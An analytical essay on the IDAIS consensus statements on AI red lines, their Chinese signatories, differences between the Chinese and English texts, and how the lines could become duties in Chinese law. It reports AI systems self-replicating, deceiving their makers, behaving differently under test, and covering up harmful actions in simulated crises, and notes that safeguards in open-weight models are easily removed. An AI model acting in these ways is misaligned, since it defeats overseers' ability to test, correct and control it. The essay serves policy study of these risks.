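# The IDAIS red lines for AI: what Chinese scientists signed and what it means for Chinese law

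## The dialogues and the five red lines

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are meetings at which senior scientists from China and the West discuss how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and how governments could prevent one. The second meeting, held in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, produced a short text, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Its 24 signatories proposed five limits. In rough paraphrase, an AI system should not copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help people develop weapons of mass destruction, carry out damaging cyberattacks on its own, or mislead its makers and regulators about any of these.

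On the second day, the scientists took the proposal to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI. The organisers' press release, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm" but does not name them or mention any commitment.

### Founders, meetings and signatories

Four scientists convened the first dialogue. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Stuart Russell teaches at the University of California, Berkeley. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu, founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR). The Safe AI Forum organises the meetings, usually with a local partner. In Beijing the partner was the Beijing Academy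 of AI (BAAI), a research institute. According to IDAIS, the forum takes no money from corporate AI laboratories.

The idea of red lines is older than the Beijing list. In October 2023 more than 20 scientists and governance experts met for three days at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, and some of them signed a statement that Tsinghua AIR published in Chinese and English. They asked governments to define "clear red lines" and to shut down any system that crossed one, but they did not list any. The Venice meeting of September 2024 was about how to enforce the Beijing list, according to the press release *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). The Shanghai meeting of July 2025 was about AI systems that deceive their makers. The fifth dialogue, in London in April 2026, was about people who use AI for cyberattacks and biological attacks. Tsinghua IIIS's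 *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists loss of control among the broader challenges that the signatories saw ahead.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, limit or shut down an AI system. The worry is mainly about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. A red line is a capability or action that no AI system should be allowed to have or take, whatever its benefits.

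The organisers' website, IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, lists the signatories from each meeting up to 2025. Thirteen of the 24 Beijing signatories are from Chinese institutions or companies. Seven are scientists: Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Yang Yaodong of Peking University, and three leaders of BAAI (Zhang Hongjiang, Huang Tiejun and Wang Zhongyuan). Xue Lan, a Tsinghua dean, is a scholar of public policy, and Fu Ying is a former vice minister of foreign affairs. The other four come from business: Zhang Peng, chief executive of the model developer Zhipu AI; Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok; Tian Tian, chief executive of the AI company RealAI; and the investor Tian Suning.

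The company names drew the most attention. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, reported that Zhang Peng and Li Hang had not voiced major concerns about frontier AI before. It added that the statement has no binding requirements, so neither company was committing to any concrete safety measure. Industry support has been uneven since. Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie, signed in Venice, and Tian Tian signed again in Shanghai alongside a co-founder of the developer StepFun. ByteDance does not reappear on the lists for 2024 and 2025, and nobody from Alibaba or DeepSeek is on any of them.

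Zhang Ya-Qin, one of the founders, attended the Venice dialogue, but his signature there is unconfirmed. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024) reports his attendance. The organisers' list of Venice signatories omits him, while their separate page of biographies tags him as one. The list is probably the better evidence, because the tags contain other mistakes. They credit Conor McGurk, a co-founder of the Safe AI Forum, with signatures at Ditchley and Beijing that appear on neither list, and they leave out Yao's signature in Shanghai. The organisers' lists include Zhang for Ditchley, Beijing and Shanghai, and Tsinghua IIIS names him among the London signatories.

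### What the five lines forbid

The signatories called their list "non-exhaustive". Its operative words are these:

- Autonomous replication or improvement: a system should not "be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". Besides exact copies, this covers the creation of new systems "of similar or greater abilities".
- Power seeking: a system should not "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence".
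- Assisting weapon development: AI systems should not "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction", nor "violate the biological or chemical weapons convention".
- Cyberattacks: a system should not "be able to autonomously execute cyberattacks" that end in "serious financial losses or equivalent harm".
- Deception: a system should not "be able to consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or how able it is to cross the other four lines.

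Every red line is written as a rule for AI systems. Courts cannot fine or imprison software, so a legislature would have to turn each line into a duty on somebody, most obviously the developer. The signatories proposed such duties. The lines also differ in the sort of thing they prohibit.

The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception forbid capabilities, so a system can cross them without causing any harm. This lets a regulator act before the damage, but "able" is hard to define. For example, it is unclear whether a model that can break into a bank unaided still counts as able after its developer trains it to refuse. The London signatories, writing about biological misuse in the statement that appears in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), described the safeguards built into current models as "fragile and routinely bypassed", particularly in open-weight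 models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run or alter them. On that evidence, a test with the safeguards on would understate what the model can do, and a statute would do better to measure ability with them off, at least where users can remove them.

The power-seeking line forbids conduct, so a system that could amass influence but never tries to does not violate it, and a regulator would have to wait for an act. Whether an act violates the line then depends almost entirely on the word "unduly". An AI agent that rents extra servers to finish a job has increased its own resources, but the text gives no benchmark for deciding whether it did so unduly. The benchmark could be what the task needed, what the operator had allowed, or what some outside rule permits. Without one, the line is close to circular, since it forbids a system to gain power that it ought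 not to gain. The phrase "actions to" also suggests purpose, which is hard to prove in a machine. An objective test, such as whether the system exceeded its written permissions, would be easier to apply.

The red line on weapons depends on how much more a person can do with the system than without it. Judging that requires a baseline (a textbook, a search engine, last year's model) and a measure of "substantially". The London signatories reported that controlled studies show "substantial virology uplift in protocol generation over Internet access alone", a protocol being a set of laboratory instructions. That is nearly the Beijing wording, but it does not establish that the line has been crossed, because help with virology protocols is not yet help with designing a weapon of mass destruction. The line also refers to the conventions, which bind states, so an AI system cannot strictly violate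 them. Perhaps the drafters meant that no system should increase anyone's ability to violate them, a reading the grammar also allows. The word "actors" has no qualifier, so on its face the line covers a nuclear-armed government's own weapons laboratory.

The word "autonomously" narrows the cyberattack line considerably. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025) distinguishes limits on harmful uses of AI by people from limits on harmful behaviour by the systems themselves. If a criminal picks the target and directs an AI model through each stage of a break-in, that is a harmful use by a person and arguably falls outside the Beijing line, although it is close to the case that most worried the signatories in London two years later. If the criminal only gives the order and the system does the rest, the line probably applies. "Serious" needs a figure or a list of protected targets, because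 a loss that ruins a clinic means little to a bank, and "equivalent harm" would require a court to put a monetary value on a day without hospital computers.

The other four lines depend on the line about deception. Regulators can learn whether a model is able to copy itself or attack a network only by testing it, and a clean result means little if the model can behave differently afterwards. But the wording is narrow. It covers only misunderstanding about the other red lines, so a model that lies to a customer about a refund does not breach it. It protects "designers or regulators" but not independent auditors, and it applies only if the system can mislead them "consistently". By July 2025 the Shanghai signatories thought that some systems already showed the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts", as IDAIS quotes them. That is evidence of deception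 in some cases, but whether it is consistent would depend on a success rate that nobody has set.

The organisers' summary in the Beijing press release blurs several of these distinctions. It describes the statement as a call to prohibit the development of systems that can "autonomously replicate, improve, seek power or deceive their creators", or that enable weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. It turns power seeking into a capability and drops "unduly". It also reduces the exception for human approval and assistance to the word "autonomously", which no longer qualifies cyberattacks, so the summary would also cover a system that only helps a human attacker. A legislature that worked from the summary would write a stricter law on power seeking and cyberattacks than one that worked from the text.

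### A test case: the model that trains its successor

The replication line is the hardest to apply to ordinary research. For example, a laboratory's managers might approve a project to train a new model. An existing model then writes the training code, generates the data, chooses which experiments to run and starts them. Staff read a weekly report and can stop the project, but they do not approve the individual steps. If the new model is more capable than the old one, it is unclear whether the old model has crossed the line.

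It has created a system of "greater abilities", so whether it crossed the red line depends on the exception for human approval and assistance. The laboratory can reasonably argue that the exception applies. Its managers explicitly approved this exact result in writing. Staff supplied the computers and reviewed the work, which is a kind of assistance, and the text doesn't require a signature for every step. Companies and hospitals approve projects this way all the time.

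A regulator could answer that approval is explicit only for what the approver knew about. If the model changed its successor's training goal in the third week, and the managers were told only in one line of a long report, they had approved the project but not the change. The exception also requires both approval and assistance, so a system that needs permission but no help can still improve itself without assistance. Read literally, the red line prohibits such a system even if the managers approved every change. The laboratory might reply that its model cannot start a training run without a key held by a member of staff, and so is not "able" to improve itself without assistance. This again raises the question of whether a system's ability should be judged with its controls in place.

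An experiment at Fudan University in Shanghai is a simpler example of the same point. Cuthbertson (2025) reported in *AI crosses ‘red line’ after learning to replicate itself* that researchers there had an AI system copy itself without human assistance and said that it had crossed a red line. On the literal reading, it crossed the line even if the researchers approved the copying by setting up the experiment, because the red line also requires human assistance.

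A statute could settle the laboratory's case either way, but it would have to specify whether approval is needed for each project, each training run or each change, and how much of the work people must do themselves. A stricter rule would restrict much automated research that its managers regard as supervised, while a looser one would allow a single approval to cover months of work that nobody had looked at closely.

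### Where the Chinese and English texts differ

Tsinghua AIR labels the English versions of the Ditchley, Venice and London statements as the originals. But officials and lawyers in China will mostly read the Chinese versions, which do not always match the English.

The Chinese title of the Beijing statement, 北京AI安全国际共识, does not mention red lines. AI Safety in China translates it as "Beijing AI Safety International Consensus", and the Chinese press has shortened it to the "Beijing consensus". Gu (2025), in *“AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家:确保高级人工智能系统的对齐与人类控制,保障人类福祉*, described the statement as a call to fit AI with the tightening headband that restrains the Monkey King in the novel *Journey to the West*, to prevent misuse of the technology. Most of the five red lines concern what a system does by itself, though Gu's description suggests a text about bad users.

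The English and Chinese texts of the Ditchley statement differ in legal meaning. In English, developers "should demonstrate to regulators' satisfaction" that their most advanced systems will not cross red lines. In the Chinese text that Tsinghua AIR printed beside it, developers must (必须) prove this to obtain the regulator's approval (批准). The Chinese describes a licence, whereas the English could mean only a duty to persuade the regulator. In the Venice summaries, the English is stricter about timing. It calls for a safety case, a reasoned argument that a model is safe, "prior to deploying" a powerful model, while the Chinese gives no deadline.

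The term for loss of control also differs. The Venice signatories wrote "loss of human control", but the Chinese version uses 失控, an everyday word for anything that gets out of hand, which doesn't specify whose control is lost. That may be one reason Chinese officials sometimes use the term more broadly than the scientists do.

The English and Chinese versions of the London statement define "non-state actors" differently. The English footnote covers individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities with the intent and capacity to misuse AI. The Chinese footnote covers anyone acting without government authorisation. A private contractor who hacks on a ministry's orders would therefore fit only the English definition, while a government employee who hacks without authorisation would fit only the Chinese one.

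## What the statements ask governments to require of developers

At all five meetings the signatories also proposed duties for developers, which a legislature could copy more easily than the red lines. In 2023 the signatories mainly wanted to keep dangerous systems from existing. Later they put more weight on proof of safety, and by 2026 they wanted developers to delay releasing systems that could do serious harm.

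### From registration to delayed release

The Ditchley statement (IDAIS, 2023) recommended mandatory registration for anyone who creates, sells or uses a model above a capability threshold. This includes "open-source copies and derivatives", so a hobbyist who runs such a model at home would have to register too. A government could enforce that against cloud companies, but would struggle to enforce it against everyone with a suitable computer. Developers of frontier models would submit to independent audits and give the authorities their risk assessments and predictions of how their systems will behave. The predictions are useful because a regulator could later compare them with what happened and learn how well the company understands its own product. If a system crossed a red line, it and all its copies would be shut down.

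The Beijing signatories extended registration to training runs. The threshold above which a developer must report to the state could be set by computing power as well as by capability. A developer can estimate computing power before training starts but can only test capability later, so with a computing threshold the government can learn of a model before it exists. The signatories also put the burden of proof on developers, so an inconclusive test would count against the company, whereas under an ordinary prohibition the regulator has to show a breach.

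IDAIS also proposed in Beijing that access to global markets should depend on an international audit of a country's regulations, not a company's product. A careful laboratory in a country with lax laws could therefore lose its export markets. Presumably the aim is to give governments a reason to legislate, but the audit could also serve as a trade barrier. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong accepts that frontier models pose real risks but objects that terms such as "safety case" and "frontier threshold" have become tools of industrial policy that shield some firms and control market access. The Beijing statement does not name an auditor, and anyone who shares Dong's suspicion would want to know who it is before agreeing.

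The Ditchley and Beijing statements ask developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and ask governments for a similar share. The Venice statement drops this figure and calls for global research funds that would grow to "a significant fraction" of the world's spending on AI research.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from the Venice meeting, proposes that each developer provide safety assurance to the authorities of its own country, meaning evidence that a system will not cross a red line. A model below certain early-warning thresholds would need only limited testing. Above them, the developer would have to submit a safety case, here meaning a quantitative analysis strong enough to convince the scientific community, and states "could" require independent experts to approve it before further training or deployment. Auditors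 would have access to staff, systems and records, and monitoring would continue after release.

Two other proposals from Venice concern governments more than companies. The first, on emergency preparedness, would have national authorities agree in advance on incident reports, contingency plans and tripwires, which are warning signs that trigger a planned response. The second calls for research into verification, so that one state could check the claims of another state's developers without seeing their secrets. The methods might include audit trails in software and mechanisms built into AI chips. Without such methods, a Chinese regulator would have to take an American safety case on trust, and vice versa.

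The Shanghai signatories repeated much of this more urgently in July 2025. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) points out that earlier statements had placed the risks largely in the future, while the Shanghai statement identified them in some existing systems. According to the organisers' summary in *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the signatories wanted mandatory safety evaluations, red-teaming (in which testers attack a system to make it misbehave) and monitoring before and after deployment. They also wanted research into "safe-by-design" systems, which would be safe from the start and need no later correction.

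Their third demand was for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" on actions that AI must never take, with an international body to coordinate verification. In Beijing, three of the five lines had forbidden abilities rather than actions. An action can leave traces that outsiders can check, for example in server logs, but only after it has happened. The signatories may therefore have made the red lines easier to verify but given up early warning.

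In London, the signatories moved further from the original idea, asking governments and developers to agree on thresholds of hacking ability that would trigger testing and a delayed release. During the delay, which would be "not necessarily permanent", vetted defenders would use the model to find and repair weaknesses. For biology, they proposed tiers of oversight like the safety levels of laboratories that handle germs. Under the Beijing list, no system should be able to carry out a damaging cyberattack on its own. Two years later, the signatories assumed that such systems would exist, and wanted hospitals and water companies protected before criminals obtained the technology. They did not withdraw the red line, and they might argue that a delay is the best measure available until governments can enforce the red line. Still, a statute modelled on the London text would eventually permit some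 releases that one modelled on the Beijing text would ban.

### "Legal compact": a statute, a contract or a treaty?

The London thresholds would have force "through a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone", according to the English version published by Tsinghua AIR. It is unclear what sort of instrument this is. In American law, a compact is an agreement between US states. At the United Nations, the word usually refers to a non-binding agreement, such as the Global Compact for Migration.

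The Chinese version, 法律契约, does not settle the question. 法律 means "law" or "legal", and 契约 is a somewhat old-fashioned word for a contract, used in the Chinese for "social contract". China's Civil Code uses 合同 for contracts, and a treaty would normally be 条约 or 公约. But the UN's compacts are also 契约 in Chinese, so perhaps the translator just followed UN usage.

The rest of the sentence has "governments and developers" set the thresholds jointly, which is odd for a treaty, since companies cannot be parties to one. A contract fits "jointly" better, but it binds only those who sign, and a company that wants to publish a dangerous model is the least likely to sign unless the government makes signing a condition of something the company needs, such as a licence. "Codified" suggests a statute, although a legislature does not need a developer's consent to pass one. The most workable reading is that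 officials and companies first negotiate the thresholds, because the companies know their models best, and a law or regulation then makes them binding on everyone, including companies that stayed away from the talks.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines is plainer than the IDAIS statements and asks for a binding international agreement by the end of 2026. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes the call as the work of more than 300 prominent figures and 90 organisations. Governments have also touched on the subject raised in London. In May 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*. Even a firm agreement of that kind would need domestic law to stop a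 developer from publishing a model.

### An open-weight release, duty by duty

Suppose a company in Shenzhen plans to publish the weights of a new model, and the model turns out to be very good at breaking into computer systems without human help. If China had adopted everything in the five statements, the company's first obligation would be to register the training run, before the model existed. The government would learn from the registration that a large model was coming, but not whether it could hack.

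Tests during training would reveal the ability and put the model above an early-warning threshold. The company would then have to write a safety case, and independent experts might have to approve it before training could continue. If the company planned to keep the model on its own servers, it could cite identity checks, user monitoring and the model's training to refuse criminal requests. If people could download the weights, the company could no longer check or monitor users, and users could train the model to stop refusing. The model isn't safe without these protections, so the company couldn't make a valid safety case for releasing the weights.

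Under the Beijing list, the company could not release the model. The London proposals would delay the release while government testers examined the model and vetted defenders used it to search for flaws in, say, hospital software, so that suppliers could fix them before anyone else had the model. After some months, the company might publish it. By then, suppliers would have fixed many of the flaws that the model can find. But a clinic that never updates its computers would still be vulnerable, and somebody could later retrain the published model to find flaws that the defenders missed.

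The remaining duties apply after release, and most of them would not work for open-weight models. The company could not monitor how strangers use the model on their own machines. Law-abiding users might register their copies, but criminals would not. The shut-down of "all copies" that the Ditchley signatories wanted would be impossible. If a company misjudges the danger of a closed model, it can withdraw access the same day it discovers the mistake, which limits the exposure to a few days or weeks. It cannot withdraw open weights, so the checks before release have to catch any danger. The London signatories thought delay "particularly important" for open-weight models because a company that waits can still publish later, but it cannot reverse a release.

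Competition weakens the argument for delay. If another developer publishes an equally capable model in the second month, waiting four more months in Shenzhen adds no protection beyond the repairs already made. The benefit of delay therefore depends on similar thresholds in the other countries that produce such models, and the London signatories singled out the United States and China as having a special responsibility to coordinate.

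The value of a delay also depends on how soon attackers would use such models. In April 2026 the London signatories predicted that within a year non-state actors "with minimal capacity" would have "certain state-level cyberattack capabilities". Some evidence supports the trend. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release for the international report that Bengio chairs, mentions underground marketplaces that sell ready-made AI tools that lower the skill an attacker needs. It adds that in 2025 an AI agent placed in the top 5 per cent of teams in a major cybersecurity competition.

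This supports the direction of the forecast but not the level of capability it predicts. A ready-made tool lets less skilled people carry out attacks, but it does not necessarily give them the abilities of a state's own hackers, and success in a competition does not show that an attack would work on a defended power grid. The signatories did not say which capabilities they had in mind, so the forecast will be hard to judge even when the year ends in April 2027. Hardening hospitals and power grids, the first item on the signatories' list, would be useful whether or not the forecast comes true, whereas delaying a model's release gives defenders more time only against that model.

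### Could a developer prove that its model is safe?

All these duties assume that somebody can tell how close a model is to a red line. The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework is the most detailed Chinese attempt to work this out. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute that co-hosted the Shanghai meeting, wrote it with Concordia AI, whose chief executive, Brian Tse, signed the statement there.

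The framework has red lines for intolerable outcomes and "yellow lines" that give early warning. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone and can be used routinely with monitoring. In the yellow zone it needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release, and in the red zone its developer should suspend development or deployment. According to Concordia AI, the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, suggested yellow and red lines at the World AI Conference in 2024. Shortly afterwards, the Venice signatories asked for early-warning thresholds. A later paper on Zhou's idea, *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), explains the yellow line in almost the same words as the Venice statement, so the two projects have probably borrowed from each other.

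To draw the lines, the laboratory starts from an unacceptable outcome and works back to the scenarios that could cause it. Each scenario combines a place where the model operates, a source of the threat and a capability that makes the harm possible. The tests then measure the capability, which takes a good deal of judgement. A score in a hacking exercise, for example, does not directly measure the risk that a hospital will lose power. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports that several participants at a discussion linked to the AI Action Summit raised the difficulty of translating between risk thresholds and capability thresholds.

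Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied the method to 18 models, eight of them Chinese, in seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication and collusion between AI agents. These areas differ slightly from the Beijing list, with persuasion and collusion added and no separate test for power seeking.

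None of the models crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion. Most were in the green zone for deception and self-replication, though some reasoning models were in the yellow zone. Shanghai AI Lab could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone for biology and chemistry. A regulator who applied the Beijing burden of proof would have to treat that result as a failure, because the developer would not have shown that its model was outside the yellow zone. The lab assigned no zone for collusion, which it regards as a risk of whole systems that cannot be assessed from one model's abilities. It also found that newer models tended to score worse on safety in cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion.

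The newest edition, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), covers 13 newer models and updates five of the areas. Lu Chaochao, who signed the Venice statement, is a co-author. The abstract does not sort the models into zones. The researchers found that recent reasoning models are considerably more persuasive than earlier ones, and that small amounts of flawed training data can make a model broadly less honest. Of the remedies they tested, one training method reduced the effect of manipulation by up to 62 per cent, but written safety reminders gave only superficial protection against agents that pick up unsafe habits as they work.

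Liu and colleagues reported that models quickly solved easy and medium hacking exercises but consistently failed those that required long planning. They added no models after 31 January 2026. In April, the London signatories wrote that frontier systems could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. The two groups may have been describing different models, but a regulator who relied on the January results to approve new models in the spring would have been using badly outdated evidence.

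Even an up-to-date test can miss things a model can do. The testers may have given the model poor instructions or too little time, or a user may later connect it to better tools. Some models can also tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, as AAP reported.

If a model fails at an attack in all of 300 independent attempts, a statistician can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that its success rate is below about 1 per cent. (As a rule of thumb, the upper limit is three divided by the number of attempts.) Criminals who ran the model a million times might still succeed thousands of times. This also assumes that their attempts resemble the tests, but criminals would look for attacks that the tests didn't cover.

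IDAIS conceded in Venice that testing gives only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model and cannot guarantee safety. The signatories therefore ask for stronger evidence. The Beijing statement mentions "quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs" alongside empirical tests. Dawn Song of Berkeley, who signed at Ditchley and in Venice, has argued for safe-by-design systems with provable guarantees, according to Concordia AI's report from its forum at the World AI Conference.

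A proof needs an exact statement of what is being proved, and nobody has written one for "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". Engineers can prove narrower things, such as that a program meets its specification or that a system has no route to the internet. Shanghai AI Laboratory's formal verification project checks the code that AI agents write, which is useful but provides little evidence of what the agents could do if they tried. So for now, a developer could perhaps prove that a model is securely contained, but not that it is harmless.

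A developer that releases a model's weights can no longer contain it. Any proof about the Shenzhen company's model would apply to the weights as published, but not to versions that users retrained. In the context of biology, the London signatories suggested acting earlier, by filtering dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. They called this one of the few options for open weights and did not expect it to last as a solution on its own.

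## What the Chinese signatories say about regulation in China

A signature on a joint statement shows that a signatory could accept the text, but not which parts they would argue for in China. Their individual statements are better evidence of that, but in them the signatories have said much less about law. Zhang Ya-Qin has come closest to proposing a list of rules for China, and some of his rules are milder than those he signed jointly.

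### Andrew Yao

Yao gives the starkest warnings. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, he said that people had found a way to create a species far more powerful than themselves, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study, quotes the speech as an example of what he says inside China.

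On 23 June 2025 he spoke at a forum on AI ethics at Tsinghua, before about a hundred students, scholars, journalists and foreign guests. Li (2025) reported in the *China Youth Daily* that he described two existential risks. Advances in biology made with AI could help someone create "mirror life", a hypothetical kind of synthetic organism, with deadly results. People could also lose control of large models, some of which had already shown that they could deceive. The next day the *South China Morning Post* printed a blunter version of this remark, that once models are intelligent enough "they will deceive people". The American research institute MIRI includes it in a collection of quotations, *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).

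Researchers close to Yao have some evidence for this. Xu Wei, vice dean of Yao's institute at Tsinghua, and his colleagues studied 14,400 simulated decisions by 12 leading models in crises such as wars and pandemics. Many of the models chose harmful actions without any malicious instruction and then tried to cover them up, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). The simulations show that models can behave this way, but not how often they do so in ordinary use.

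At Tsinghua, Yao proposed technical remedies. He said the urgent task was to develop better methods of evaluation and alignment (making a system's goals and behaviour fit what people want). He thought game theory might help with alignment, but he had more confidence in provably safe AI, in which every step meets a mathematical standard of safety. He added that nobody should build a system that might go wrong. Taken literally, that would rule out every current frontier model, which is stricter than anything in the IDAIS statements. Yao did not say who would enforce it. He also said that today's models were not yet "arrogant" (嚣张) enough to destroy the world, and that in the long run people must bring the matter under proper 管制, a word that can mean government regulation or simply control.

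A month later, at the 2025 World AI Conference, he called for stronger safety governance. His reason, according to Jin (2025) in *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*, was that AI lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithms. He also recommended Shanghai as a centre for this work. Yao did not mention a statute, a regulator or a penalty in any of these remarks, so the only evidence of what he thinks Chinese law should require is the demands he signed with others.

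### Zhang Ya-Qin

Zhang took the red lines to a government audience within two weeks of the Beijing dialogue. On 24 March 2024 he spoke at the China Development Forum in Beijing, which the State Council's research centre hosts, on a panel that the centre's deputy director chaired. China Development Research Foundation's *人工智能发展与治理专题研讨会* (2024) summarises his five proposals:

- label digital humans and other AI agents, as publishers label advertisements;
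- register each robot to a person or company that answers for it;
- supervise large models in grades, according to where people use them;
- spend more on research into the risks;
- set red lines, for which he cited the Beijing statement.

He presented the red lines as something for countries to work on together, and did not ask for a Chinese statute.

Zhang (2024), in *人工智能发展的一些观点*, set out much the same programme in more detail on 6 June. Zhang proposes registering agents and robots themselves, whereas the joint statements propose that developers register models and training runs. Each agent or robot is a subordinate (从属体) that must be tied to a legal principal (主体), so that the authorities can trace who is responsible when something goes wrong. A pedestrian injured by a delivery robot, for example, would always have someone to sue. It is less clear who that would be if one company had trained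 the model, another had built the robot and a third was operating it. The scheme would also do little about self-replication, since an agent that copied itself onto rented servers would create unregistered copies.

At the Boao Forum for Asia in March 2026, he again wanted every agent to have a clear responsible entity, according to the headline of GMT8 Press' *This year can be called the first year of AI intelligent entities* (2026). Official policy has since moved in a similar direction. Legal Daily's *合理配置智能体应用中网络安全保护义务* (2026) describes a national plan that includes assessing and filing AI agents, although a filing for a product does not necessarily identify who is responsible for each copy in use.

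Zhang's grades depend mostly on how an AI system is used, whereas the Venice thresholds depend on what it can do. He wants strict standards for medicine and self-driving cars, and an evaluation system with measures such as accuracy, response speed, use of resources and privacy. A general-purpose chatbot that no hospital or carmaker uses could therefore be placed in a low grade even if it could help somebody design a pathogen. Zhang also asks for safety tests, and a regulator could extend them to dangerous capabilities, but his text does not mention any such capabilities.

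Zhang asks companies, national funds and research institutions to put at least 10 per cent of their investment in large models into research on risk. Yicai Global reported the same percentage from his speech in March. This is a smaller share than the third of research budgets that he signed up to at Ditchley and in Beijing, but it may be a share of a larger total. For example, a company might invest 10 billion yuan in large models, mostly in chips and data centres, and have a research budget of 2 billion. Ten per cent of its investment would be 1 billion yuan, while a third of its research budget would be about 670 million. If "investment" covers only research, he is asking for less than a third of what he signed up to.

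His June text repeats the red lines on replication and power seeking almost word for word, then replaces the other three with an ellipsis, probably as shorthand. In *抓住人工智能大机遇*, a foreword for a Chinese science journal, Zhang (2025) wrote that the risk of malicious use in the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear fields had risen from low to medium, that deception and resistance to human supervision were becoming more prominent in models, and that regulation was lagging behind. He proposed no new rule in the foreword. He also predicted that the industry would be about 80 per cent open source, and praised openness for lowering the barriers to innovation. A few months later he signed the London statement, which warns that AI is also lowering the barriers to attack.

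### Binding duties, flexible rules or agreement between states

Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research at Tsinghua, made a case for legal compulsion that did not depend on predictions about superintelligence. He argued in 2022 that "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary", since nobody can fully explain or steer a neural network. He wanted legal constraints against deliberate misuse, and supervision of the whole process of research, development and use to prevent accidents. The essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* adds that he dismissed the danger of AI-made weapons at the time and worried more about deepfake fraud. The law he wanted might therefore have missed most of the red lines. He did not sign the Beijing statement, although he is chief scientist of RealAI, whose chief executive did.

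Huang Tiejun of BAAI, who signed the red lines, also signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. By 2025 he preferred to speed up defences, saying that one should build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear for fear that it is too sharp. He has also called for as much investment in responding to risks as in development. According to the same essay, BAAI has not produced much safety research.

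Xue Lan makes the best case for flexible rules. On the same panel as Zhang Ya-Qin in March 2024, he said that every law must go through rounds of argument and consultation while the technology advances quickly. He added that officials do not know what risks the technology may bring, companies do not know what worries officials most, and sometimes the two sides share a "common ignorance" (共同无知). A detailed statute written in those conditions could easily regulate the wrong thing. He recommended self-regulation by companies and "agile governance", in which the authorities revise rules as the technology changes. Tests of AI hacking ability go out of date quickly, which supports his argument.

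According to the forum's summary, he also said that preventing AI risks costs far more than the harm they might do. That would be a reason not to regulate at all, a strange position for someone who had just signed the Beijing statement. He probably meant that misuse is cheap and prevention is expensive, as the beginning of the sentence says.

By March 2026 he was more specific. Zhao, Wu and Xu (2026), in *人工智能治理*, report that he spoke at that year's forum about OpenClaw, a popular tool for running AI agents. Researchers had examined 3,984 of its add-on "skills" and found security problems in 36.8 per cent. Xue wanted technical controls that would let people check, interrupt and trace what agents do. He also wanted clear responsibilities for users and platforms, and graded supervision that was "inclusive and prudent" (包容审慎), a phrase that usually signals a light touch towards new industries.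 So he belongs among those who prefer flexible rules, but he would not leave everything to the companies.

Agile governance has trouble with irreversible mistakes, such as the release of a dangerous open-weight model. A law could deal with this by setting a fixed duty to prove safety before release, while letting a regulator revise the thresholds. Such a law would be compatible with Xue's speeches and the statements he signed, although he has not proposed it in these terms.

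Fu Ying puts agreement between states first, which makes sense if one country's restraint achieves little on its own. In an English-language article for the *South China Morning Post* in February 2025, she urged the leading AI powers to keep work on catastrophic risks separate from their rivalry, though she admitted that few people saw much promise in this. As Singer and colleagues summarise it, the article contains no proposal for Chinese law. She also disagreed with Bengio, her fellow signatory, about open-source models, accepting that they may be easier to misuse but arguing that their transparency helps people find problems.

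Xiao Qian, the deputy director of Fu's centre at Tsinghua, makes a similar case to Chinese readers. In Tsinghua CISS's *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理*, she writes that unofficial dialogues reduce miscalculation, and that AI safety is one of the few fields where China and the United States still have constructive contact. But Dong (2025), in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, also published on the centre's website, argued that the apparent consensus at such meetings hides "a profound paradox".

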